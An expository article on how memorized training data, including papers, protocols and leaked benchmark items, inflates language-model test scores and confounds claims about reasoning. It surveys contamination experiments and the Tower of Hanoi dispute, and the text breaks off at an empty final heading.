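# Memorized scientific literature as a confound in tests of AI reasoning

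## Knowledge-lean tasks and the inference from a score to reasoning ability

Researchers usually test whether an AI system can reason by setting it problems and counting the correct answers. Some of these problems require very little specialist knowledge, so that a high score will reflect reasoning rather than memory. This is hard to guarantee with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them on enormous quantities of text, including scientific papers, laboratory protocols and worked solutions to mathematics problems. A model can answer a question correctly because that text contained the answer or the decisive step. A score that includes answers recalled this way overstates how well the model reasons.

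### Knowledge-lean and knowledge-rich tasks

The idea of a test that needs no special knowledge comes from the psychology of human problem solving. In the 1950s and 1960s, most experimenters in the field used puzzles whose instructions tell solvers everything they need to know. VanLehn (1988), in the survey *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, calls such tasks knowledge-lean and uses the Tower of Hanoi as his standard example. Three disks of different sizes sit on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move all three to the rightmost peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Anyone who has read those rules can start and, with enough trial and error, will finish. Knowledge-lean tasks can still be hard. Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, an article summarizing their theory as it stood in 1970,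 note that most people find a five-disk version very difficult even though it has only 243 possible arrangements.

Knowledge-rich tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, are those where even the minimum a solver has to know would fill many pages of instructions.

Instructions are never quite complete, so the definition has to allow for common knowledge. VanLehn describes a nine-year-old girl working on a puzzle about three men who must cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. She assumed that the men could not swim across, as the puzzle's author expected, although nobody had told her so. A knowledge-lean task is one that a solver can do by reasoning from what the item states plus such common knowledge. Whether a task qualifies depends on what counts as a solution. VanLehn lists chess among the knowledge-rich domains, while Goldwater, in *Cognitive Modeling*, a set of university lecture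 slides, puts it beside the Tower of Hanoi on the knowledge-lean side. Both placements are defensible, because the rules of chess fit on a page but playing well takes years of study.

VanLehn notes that some people who attempt the Tower of Hanoi are puzzle fanatics who already know a lot about it. The task is still knowledge-lean, because nobody needs that knowledge to solve it. This matters for testing machines because the label describes only the minimum a solver must know. A particular solver may know much more, so the label doesn't show whether the solver relied on prior knowledge or worked out the moves.

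### Training data, cutoffs and contamination

A language model can come to a test having seen far more material than any puzzle fanatic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such a model. They first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, they use these examples to train a neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a short word or a piece of one. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths slightly to make the right continuation more likely. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. The training data is all the text used in both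 stages.

The finished model contains only the adjusted connection strengths, with no file of the original texts, but these strengths can encode some texts well enough for the model to reproduce them word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) examined models whose connection strengths anyone can download, and found that memorization varied widely across books and models. At the high end, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorized a few entire books.

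AI developers deliberately include scientific literature in training data. Most disclose little about their sources, but the developers of the open OLMo models publish theirs. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists academic papers, STEM preprints, mathematical web pages, proofs and Wikipedia among the sources for OLMo 2, whose 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 4 trillion tokens of the mixture. For its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a pool of 28.7 million science PDFs, which supplied about 5% of the 100 billion tokens in one later stage of training.

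A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data, and its effect can be seen in the model's answers. *Priced Guidance* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 only the titles of 849 papers and asked for each paper's problem, method and findings, while a second model scored the replies against the real content. Scores were high for papers up to November 2025 and then dropped sharply. Some of a paper's content can be guessed from its title, but guessing should work about as well for a paper from 2026 as for one from 2024, so the drop suggests that the model remembered the earlier papers.

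Contamination occurs when training data contains test items or material that gives their answers away. In the plainest case, developers trained the model on the test questions themselves. Less obviously, an item in a scientific test can be new even though the paper or protocol behind it was in the training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that keeping the test secret does not prevent this, because the source was public before anybody wrote the item.

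If two students score 92% on the same exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other after looking at the answer key, nobody can tell them apart from the score. Access to the key is a confound, a second cause of a high score mixed with the ability the exam is supposed to measure. Contamination is the same kind of confound in tests of models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) observes that it can even spoil comparisons between two methods of reasoning, since a model that retrieves memorized answers isn't using either method.

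### From a correct answer to a claim about reasoning

Testers seldom write out the argument that takes them from a score to an ability. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The item states everything a solver needs beyond common knowledge.
2. The model answers the item correctly.
3. The only route to that answer is reasoning from what the item states.
4. So the model can reason in this way on new problems.

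Test writers work hard on the first premise, and they can check the second against an answer key. The third does not follow from the first, although people tend to assume it does. Even when an item states everything a solver needs to reason out the answer, the solver can ignore that information and answer without reasoning.

DNA purification is a routine job in a biology laboratory. A technician breaks open cells, mixes the contents with a strong salt solution and passes the liquid through a column containing a silica membrane, to which the DNA sticks. The technician then washes salt and debris off the column with an ethanol solution and discards that liquid. Finally, the technician passes a little water through the column to release the DNA and keeps the liquid that comes out. A test writer could turn this protocol into a question by replacing the ethanol wash with water, stating that the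 final tube contained no DNA, and asking why.

The item is knowledge-lean as long as it describes the last step, because that step shows that water releases DNA from the column. One solver infers from this that washing with water released the DNA early, so it left with the waste. Another remembers that the printed protocol uses ethanol for the wash and names the water as the fault. Both write that the wash should have been ethanol, and both get the mark. Asking for a reason may not separate them either. Manuals for DNA kits often have a troubleshooting page, and a wash without ethanol is a likely entry under "no DNA", so the second solver may remember the explanation along with the correction.

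The item gave both solvers enough information, and both answered correctly. But the second solver could answer from memory without reasoning, so its answer does not support a conclusion about how it would handle new problems. Suppose a laboratory built an unusual column that held DNA in water and released it in ethanol, and the test writer included that fact in the item. The solver who reasons would read it and look for the fault elsewhere. The solver who remembers would still recommend ethanol for the wash, which would now remove the DNA. This second solver may be able to reason and have had no need to on the original item, so its correct answer there is not evidence either way.

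A model's test score combines the answers it recalls with those it reasons out. Suppose it recalls the answers to a share *q* of the items, always correctly, and reasons its way to the correct answer on a share *a* of the rest. Its score is then *s* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*, which gives *a* = (*s* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). With a score of 80%, the model's success rate at reasoning is 80% if it recalled nothing, 60% if it recalled half the items, and zero if it recalled four-fifths of them. Even under these simple assumptions, the score alone can't determine *a*, because *q* is also unknown. Real recall is patchier, and the items a model remembers may be easier or harder than the others.

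### What a correct answer left open before language models

Inferring reasoning ability from a score on a knowledge-lean task was safer with people, though never completely safe. Simon and Newell estimated that a person needs five to ten seconds to store one symbol in long-term memory, and noted that a system able to store symbols in milliseconds might solve problems in quite different ways. In one of their puzzles, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit and the solver is told only that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less by working on the columns they know most about. They start with D + D, which is 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries to the next column, and they work out the other letters from there.

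To test whether people worked this way, Simon and Newell checked not only the answer but also the order in which people filled in the letters, what they said while thinking aloud, and their eye movements. They applied a similar standard to their own theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist. Its correct proofs were only a first step, because they did not show whether the program found proofs as people do. Simon and Newell's article also prints the full solution to the DONALD puzzle, so a language model trained on the article might give the answer without working through the columns.

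People stop searching for a solution once a problem becomes familiar. VanLehn recounts an experiment in which Hinsley, Hayes and Simon read algebra word problems aloud, slowly. More than half the subjects identified the type of problem before they had heard a fifth of the text, and one needed only the words "A river steamer". *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a widely used set of mathematics problems called MATH-500, and accuracy remained high when the models received only part of each question. The algebra subjects still needed the numbers to solve a problem, whereas a model that answers correctly when an essential premise is missing cannot have derived the answer from the premises. The same paper also reports strong results for these models on recently introduced mathematics tests, so their scores on older tests probably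 reflect both ability and memory, which makes those scores hard to interpret.

One remedy is to read the model's working, which Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, recommend over counting final answers. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. But a model can recall working as well as answers. Qwen2.5 produced structured solutions on the familiar problems, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* takes as a sign that the training data may have contained the problems together with detailed solutions. An answer without working is also hard to interpret, because the model may have memorized the solution or computed it internally. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) offers both explanations for its finding that models sometimes solved school-level word problems with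 no written reasoning.

Many cases also fall between rote recall and reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has met three school mathematics questions of a certain style and another that has met ten thousand. The next question may take step-by-step work from the first model and little more than habit from the second. One could object that expertise consists of this kind of habit, and VanLehn's survey partly supports the objection, describing expertise as largely recognition replacing search. The reply in Angulo and colleagues is that prior access counts as contamination only relative to a claim. A remembered protocol is exactly what the user wants if the claim is that a model can help with standard DNA purification, but it is irrelevant to a claim that the model can find faults in unpublished protocols.

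Recall does not always raise a model's score. In *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of how well models predict which papers a conference will accept, GPT-5.5 recognized many of the test papers, in line with its training cutoff, but was no more accurate on those than on the papers it did not recognize.

### Why it matters for tests of dangerous capability

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities particularly need to distinguish recall from reasoning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A model that can only repeat published steps still poses a risk because it gives novices faster access to the literature, but that risk is roughly limited to what the literature covers. A model that can solve unpublished problems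 could also help someone whose attempt has failed for a reason no manual covers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that evaluations which fail to separate memorization from generalization may overstate what models can safely do in deployment. In a dangerous-capability test, the same mistake would lead an evaluator to conclude that a model can troubleshoot new problems when it has only recalled published solutions.

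## Kinds of leaked material and how much each raises a score

How much recall inflates a score depends partly on what leaked. A model trained on a web page that prints a test question with its answer can respond almost entirely from memory, while a general textbook on the subject still leaves it nearly all the reasoning to do. Researchers disagree about how many of the many kinds of text between these extremes count as contamination. Some have measured the effect on scores directly by deliberately adding test questions to training data.

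### From exact copies to known techniques

The DNA wash-step question can illustrate each kind of leak. In it, a technician washes the column with water instead of ethanol and finds no DNA in the final tube.

The most direct leak is an exact copy of the question with its answer, perhaps on a website where someone has posted the whole test. The model then only has to continue text it has already seen. Everyone calls this contamination. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) generally don't apply the term to a page that prints the question alone, because it lacks the correct answer, but they note that other researchers do.

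A semantic duplicate has the same content in different words. For example, a student might write on a forum that she rinsed her column with water and lost her DNA, and get the reply that the rinse needed ethanol. A model trained on this exchange still has to recognize that the test describes the same mistake. Palavalli and colleagues count paraphrases as contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) also counts training texts that pose a more general problem or supply the key insight. A post explaining why wash solutions contain ethanol would probably qualify, but calling it contamination is debatable because it is also ordinary teaching material.

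In source-document leakage, the question is new, but the protocol it is based on was in the training data. The model has to compare the procedure in the question with the one it remembers, find the changed step and explain why the change matters. Existing definitions don't settle whether this is contamination. Palavalli and colleagues define contamination as any leakage that signals the correct answer to at least one test item, and a protocol that specifies ethanol does that. But they also describe contaminated text as derived from the test, for instance by rewording it, whereas here the test writer derived the question from the text. Angulo and colleagues judge a leak by what the score is supposed to show, which makes more sense.

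A worked solution to a problem of the same type, such as a troubleshooting example about an RNA column with a fault in a different step, is further from the question. The model has to adapt the method and work through new details. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, separate this case from the ones above. They define test-data contamination as training data that includes the test examples and their answers, and task contamination as training data that includes other examples of the same task, so that testers can no longer claim the model is attempting the task for the first time. Nwadike and colleagues, whose model with ten thousand practice problems is a case of task contamination, regard test-data contamination as more severe. Palavalli and colleagues wouldn't call the practice problems contamination, because they class what a model learns from them as prior task understanding.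 That view is reasonable if the claim is only that the model can do problems of this type, but less so if the claim is that it can cope with an unfamiliar type.

A known technique is even further from the answer. An example is tracing a lost product by asking at which step it could have left the column. The model must still recognize that the technique applies and then apply it itself. If this were contamination, every textbook would count as a contaminant. The exception is an item that is hard only because the technique is hard to find, as in some competition mathematics, where one trick reduces the problem to routine algebra. A model that remembers the trick skips the part the item was meant to test.

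How much a leak helps depends on how often the material appeared in the training data as well as how closely it matches the question. A model may recall a protocol that appeared in hundreds of theses and kit manuals but not an exact copy that appeared once.

### The arithmetic of inflation

Suppose a model can recall something useful about a share *m* of the items on a test. It answers a fraction *h* of those items correctly and would have answered a fraction *c* correctly without recall. Recall then raises its score by *m*(*h* − *c*).

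Suppose 40% of the items leaked (*m* = 0.4) and the model gets 95% of them right (*h* = 0.95), but would have gotten 35% right without the leak (*c* = 0.35). The leak inflates its score by 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.35) = 0.24, or 24 percentage points. If the model also gets 35% of the other items right, it scores 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.59, or 59% instead of 35%.

The same amount of recall adds only 2 points when *c* is 0.90, because the model would usually answer correctly without it. Leakage therefore distorts scores most on tests that a model would otherwise fail, and these are the tests that people cite when they claim a new ability. Recall can also lower a score. On the question about the unusual column that releases DNA in ethanol, a model that repeats the standard advice gets the answer wrong, so *h* is zero.

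The variable *m* is the share of items that the model can recall. It is easily confused with the share that appears somewhere in the model's training data, which may be far larger. The formula assumes that leaked items don't help the model with the rest of the test, but on some tests they do.

### Planting test questions in training data

Nobody outside the developer can measure *c* for a commercial model, because that would require training a second copy without the leaked material. Researchers can train such a copy for small models of their own.

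In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models on educational web text mixed with questions from seven benchmarks. To answer correctly, a model only had to rate the right option as more likely than the others. Some questions appeared in the training text 4 times, some 12 and some 144, while 10,000 never appeared. The models ranged from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters.

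| Model size | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

The larger model gained much more from a few copies. If 40% of a test had appeared twelve times in its training data, the formula gives an inflation of 0.4 × (0.82 − 0.52), or 12 points. A single copy often made a difference of only one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

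Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied models that must write out a solution, which is harder than choosing between options, where a slight preference for the right one is enough. They used MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems, each with a worked solution. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test set. They kept the total amount of text the same for each model size, so every copy displaced ordinary text.

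With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of the clean models. At around 100 copies they jumped to the maximum. A hundred copies is a very large leak, roughly 2% of the 344-million-parameter model's training text (about 1.4 million tokens per copy, out of about 6.9 billion in total). By contrast, a 774-million-parameter model in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues gained 15 points from four copies that made up about 0.01% of its training text. The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a leak too small to help a model write a solution still seems able to help it pick a multiple-choice answer.

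Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one reworded with the same numbers and one with the same wording but new numbers, which also changed the answers. The contaminated models did no better on either version than clean ones. The researchers conclude that the models had memorized the text verbatim and learned no mathematics that they could use elsewhere. This is convincing for these models, but the clean ones solved almost none of the problems either. The experiment doesn't rule out that a larger model that can already do algebra could learn something more general from the same leaked solutions.

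As the number of leaked copies grows, a model's predictions of the leaked text improve well before its score does. Researchers measure prediction by the loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss on the MATH solutions to the curve *L* = *E* + *kC*⁻ᵅ, where *C* is the amount of computation used in training and *E* is the floor that the loss approaches as computation grows without limit. The floor fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.035 with 316. A single copy took almost all the models below the estimated floor for training with no copies. If the curve holds, no amount of training without a leak would bring the loss that low. The single copy did not raise the scores, because a model can predict a solution's wording better and still get the answer wrong.

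Long answers are harder to recall than short ones because one wrong token can take the model off the memorized text. A model that picks each token correctly with probability 0.99 reproduces 100 tokens 37% of the time and 400 tokens only 2% of the time. Heavily contaminated models can avoid this decline because their predictions become more certain as the text continues. In the fitted curves, the surprisal (negative log probability) of the *t*-th token shrinks roughly as *t*⁻ᵅ, with a separate *α* for each curve. If *α* exceeds 1 and the surprisal shrinks toward zero instead of a positive floor, the total surprisal stays bounded however long the solution is, and so the chance of reproducing all of it doesn't approach zero.

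Adding randomness to a model's output removes much of the gain from leaked material. A model's temperature setting controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen ten copies or fewer, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by up to a factor of 40.

### The contamination paradox

These results suggest that even modest leaks matter, but the same researchers found that large ones can have no detectable effect when a model trains for much longer. The models described so far trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that, under the Chinchilla scaling law, makes efficient use of a fixed amount of computation. Commercial developers usually train on much more. Bordt and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 3 70B trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. When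 they trained their own 124-million-parameter model on twice the Chinchilla amount, twelve copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points. At fifteen times the Chinchilla amount, twelve copies had no detectable effect.

Bordt and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. They put all the copies early in training, then trained the model on fresh text for about five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. By the end, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. They also inserted four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

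Part of the explanation lies in weight decay, a routine feature of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. An adjustment made *n* steps ago survives only in the proportion

*w* = (1 − *γ*₁*λ*)(1 − *γ*₂*λ*) … (1 − *γ*ₙ*λ*),

where *γ* is the learning rate at each step and *λ* is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of an old adjustment, and after 100,000 steps about 5% is left. On this basis Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. This is a rough guide, since early examples also influence the course of later training. In their experiments forgetting was faster than weight decay alone would predict. It also depended on new material, and stalled when they kept repeating the same 100 million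 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues saw a similar effect on MATH. Extra training on fresh text made clean models better at predicting the test solutions and heavily contaminated models worse. They also fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on a small, chosen set of examples, in this case MATH's separate training problems. This helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set and hurt those that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, though, fine-tuning improved the models' predictions in 14 of 17 conditions. The models were learning some mathematics while losing memorized answers, and for the most contaminated ones the loss outweighed the gain. Worse test results after fine-tuning may therefore reflect the loss of memorized answers rather than damage to the model.

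*The Contamination Paradox*, a short 2025 paper whose first author is also Schaeffer, explains why leakage can have a large effect or almost none. Whether a model memorizes a test depends on the model's number of parameters and on how much memorizing the test would reduce its total loss. That reduction depends on the leaked test's share of the training text. When the test makes up 2% of the text, memorizing it noticeably improves the model's predictions of its training data. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, one copy of the MATH test set is about one ten-millionth of the text, so memorizing it barely changes the total loss. A hundred copies would have greatly raised the score of one of the small models but might well have little effect in a run of that size.

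Larger models fit this account. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) analysed models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose training data contained planted test items. The 8-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to a few copies of an item when it trained on 100 billion tokens than on 500 billion. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens showed large effects only when the items appeared many times. The results for four copies are less certain, because differences in item difficulty could produce effects of a similar size.

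Heavily trained models can still recall some of their training data. Llama 3 70B was trained far beyond the Chinchilla amount and still appears to have memorized a few whole books. Popular texts appear in many copies throughout the training data, and Bordt and colleagues found that repetitions spread evenly over training left the strongest trace. Models also have little time to forget material they see late in training, including the science PDFs in one of Olmo 3's later training stages and everything used in fine-tuning.

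### Semantic duplicates and soft contamination

Developers usually try to remove test items from training data by string matching. A typical filter deletes any document that shares a run of 13 words or 50 characters with a test item. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used this kind of filter to remove MATH problems from a training set but conceded that it could not strongly guarantee that none remained, because people post reworded versions online. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) also warned that simple paraphrasing can defeat such checks.

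The DNA question describes a technician who washed a column with water and found an empty tube. A kit manual might give away the answer with the line "Low yield: confirm that ethanol was added to the wash buffer", yet the two texts have hardly a phrase in common. Spiesberger and colleagues give an example from programming, a test item that asks for a function to flatten a list of nested lists. The training data contained a function that does this, but with different variable names and a different method, so a search for matching strings finds almost nothing.

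Spiesberger and colleagues measured how common such duplicates are and how much they raise scores. They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's published training data, made up of a 1% sample of the pre-training text and all of the post-training text. An embedding model turned each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. For every test item, the researchers retrieved the training passages with the most similar lists. Such passages often share only a topic, so a language model judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs the first model had accepted.

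Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates of MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises for beginners, and CodeForces, a benchmark of competition programming problems. Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate in the searched text, as did 76% of CodeForces items. Of the string-matching filters that developers have described in publications, none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% for CodeForces and less than 1% for MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

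Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pre-training text and the judge missed some duplicates. But false matches could also inflate the figures. The judge looked at 100 or more candidates for each item. If it wrongly accepted one unrelated passage in every hundred, about 63% of items without any duplicate would still appear to have one. In a hand-checked sample it wrongly accepted up to 5.5%, so the 76% figure depends heavily on the second check. The results for each item's single closest match are less exposed to this problem, and they still show a lot of overlap for data that had already been filtered, at 28% for CodeForces and about 90% for MBPP.

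To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. The benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require several steps of deduction. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, along with reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark. As a control, they fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate passages most similar to the test items. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ranges where they tried several kinds of duplicate or several sources of similar passages.

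| Fine-tuning material | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**, none | 66.0 (whole test) | – | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| Merely similar passages | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| **ZebraLogic**, none | 36.9 (whole test) | – | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
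| Merely similar passages | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP**, none | 46.4 (whole test) | – | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Merely similar passages | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The largest gains were about 22 points, on MuSR, and they were the same for the half of the items with leaked copies and the half without. With exact copies of half the items, the formula *m*(*h* − *c*) predicts a rise of 11 points over the whole test. The actual rise was about twice that, because the items with no leaked copy improved as well. The model can't have recalled the answers to those items, so their gain came from practice on the duplicates, which were other murder mysteries of the same kind. In Li and Flanigan's terms, test-data contamination produced an effect that looks like task contamination.

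Palavalli and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-2 Large, a much older and weaker model. On summarization and question answering, extra training on other examples from the same dataset often helped as much as extra training on the test examples themselves. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measures the gap between a model's results on original and reworded questions. It reports an effect of +0.187 when models trained on a leaked test set and about zero when they trained only on the benchmark's official practice examples. Practice should improve results on both kinds of question about equally, so the near-zero effect doesn't rule out a benefit like the one Palavalli and colleagues found.

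Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern shallow generalization, meaning that gains spread to other items in the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. The evidence that gains mostly don't spread to related benchmarks is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the benchmark paired with MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%. A test that hard might not show an improvement even if there was one. The benchmark paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which are a poor match for logic puzzles. The MBPP pairing is the best of the three, since both benchmarks are sets of short programming tasks. There the gain did transfer, and accuracy on the related benchmark rose by about 12 points.

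The control with merely similar passages is meant to test whether any training on the same topic would have raised scores as much. On MuSR these passages barely changed the score, but they weren't very similar, because the searched text contained nothing like a MuSR mystery. The MBPP passages were closer. The model scored 48.8% after training on them, compared with 53.6% on half of the problems after training on semantic duplicates of the other half. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The control therefore rules out loosely related text as an explanation for the MuSR gain, but it establishes little about closely related text.

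Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic training mixture than duplicates of one test alone. From their MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on 10,000 ordinary examples, then did the same with 500 of those examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated versions scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on the duplicated items and 10 to 11 points higher on the other items. A version of the abstract on one researcher's website, headed *soft contamination*, gives 13 to 19 points for the items that weren't duplicated, so the exact size of that gain isn't settled.

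The word "realistic" also needs some qualification. The rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are among the most duplicated material on the internet, and the searched Olmo 3 data contained no duplicates of MuSR at all. Because the researchers duplicated 125 items at once, 5% of the fine-tuning examples were murder mysteries. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 also arose because the clean version's score on the items without duplicates fell from 57% to 51% with further training. The two Qwen models are better evidence, since their clean versions improved and the contaminated ones still finished about 10 points ahead.

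One could also object that this doesn't matter to users, because models trained on examples of every common task will be useful even if they generalize shallowly. Spiesberger and colleagues accept part of this objection, and they warn against reading their results as proof that progress is an illusion. But they reply that a score obtained this way no longer measures performance on new kinds of problem, and that developers who report it should say so.

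### Applying the results to scientific tests

None of these experiments planted a scientific paper or laboratory protocol in training data and then asked new questions based on it. The models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and could do almost no mathematics without the leak. The evidence on how common duplicates are comes from coding problems. Every MBPP item has a duplicate, which is unsurprising because there are few ways to word a beginner's task such as flattening a list. Harder CodeForces problems had fewer duplicates than easy ones, and questions about a specialized laboratory procedure may have fewer still.

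If a test writer bases every question on a published protocol, the share of items whose source document is in the training data could be close to 100%, even if nobody has ever discussed the questions themselves. However, *m* would be smaller because a model won't have memorized every protocol in its training data. The fact needed to answer a question is also often short. To recall a MATH solution, a model may have to reproduce hundreds of tokens without error, whereas for the DNA question it only has to recall that the wash contains ethanol. In this respect, protocol questions are more like the multiple-choice benchmarks, where four copies raised accuracy by 15 points, than the MATH problems, where ten copies had almost no effect.

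## Puzzles and mathematics problems with published solutions

Rule-based puzzles and self-contained mathematics problems are the purest knowledge-lean tasks, but the famous ones have published solutions that a language model may remember.

### The Tower of Hanoi as a remembered method

The Tower of Hanoi has a short general solution. To move *n* disks from the left peg to the right one:

1. Move the top *n* − 1 disks to the middle peg.
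2. Move the largest disk to the right peg.
3. Move the *n* − 1 disks from the middle peg onto the largest disk.

Moving *n* − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one fewer disk, so the solver applies the same three steps, repeating until one disk is left. If *T*(*n*) is the number of moves, then *T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1 with *T*(1) = 1, which gives *T*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk can't reach the right peg until all the others are on the middle one. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

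This method takes some reasoning to discover but very little to carry out. In a version without recursion, the solver moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Anyone who remembers that rule and which direction to start in can move a stack of any height without planning.

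Testers often add disks to make the Tower of Hanoi harder. This defeats a solver that has memorized only the seven moves for three disks. If the solver has memorized the general method, the extra disks test only whether it can follow a long procedure without making a mistake.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles because they suspected that familiar mathematics tests were contaminated. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and checked every move with a simulator. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzle passed a certain size.

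Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on Hanoi than on a river-crossing puzzle, a contrast that bears on recall. In the river crossing, several actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The model was nearly perfect on Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. On Hanoi with ten disks, its first mistake often came around move 100, while on the river crossing it got no further than move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so they may not have appeared often in the models' training data.

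That explanation has a factual problem. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, points out that solutions for three pairs and a two-person boat are easy to find, including on Wikipedia, under older names such as the jealous husbands problem. The reply quotes the Apple paper as saying that examples with more than two pairs are scarce, but the revised paper refers only to "larger" puzzles. The reply argues that Claude's failure, if anything, suggests it was trying to solve the puzzle rather than repeating a stored solution.

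The same reply contains what may be the best evidence of recall in the dispute. Models seemed to do much better on the three-pair puzzle when the prompt used a familiar name instead of referring to actors and agents. Sometimes the final answer was correct even though the chain of thought had not reached it. The puzzle's logic was the same, so the familiar name most likely helped the models retrieve a solution. However, this observation was informal and had no published numbers, and familiar wording might also make the rules easier to follow.

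The two puzzles also differ in that Hanoi has a simple fixed routine, while the river crossing requires a search. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the search for an 11-move crossing is far smaller than the search for a 255-move Hanoi solution. They are right about the sizes, since six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, allow at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, while eight disks on three pegs allow 3⁸ = 6,561. But a solver that has the Hanoi routine never searches those arrangements. One would expect the same contrast in results whether a model remembered the routine or derived it, because the routine is easy to follow either way.

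### Output limits and impossible puzzles

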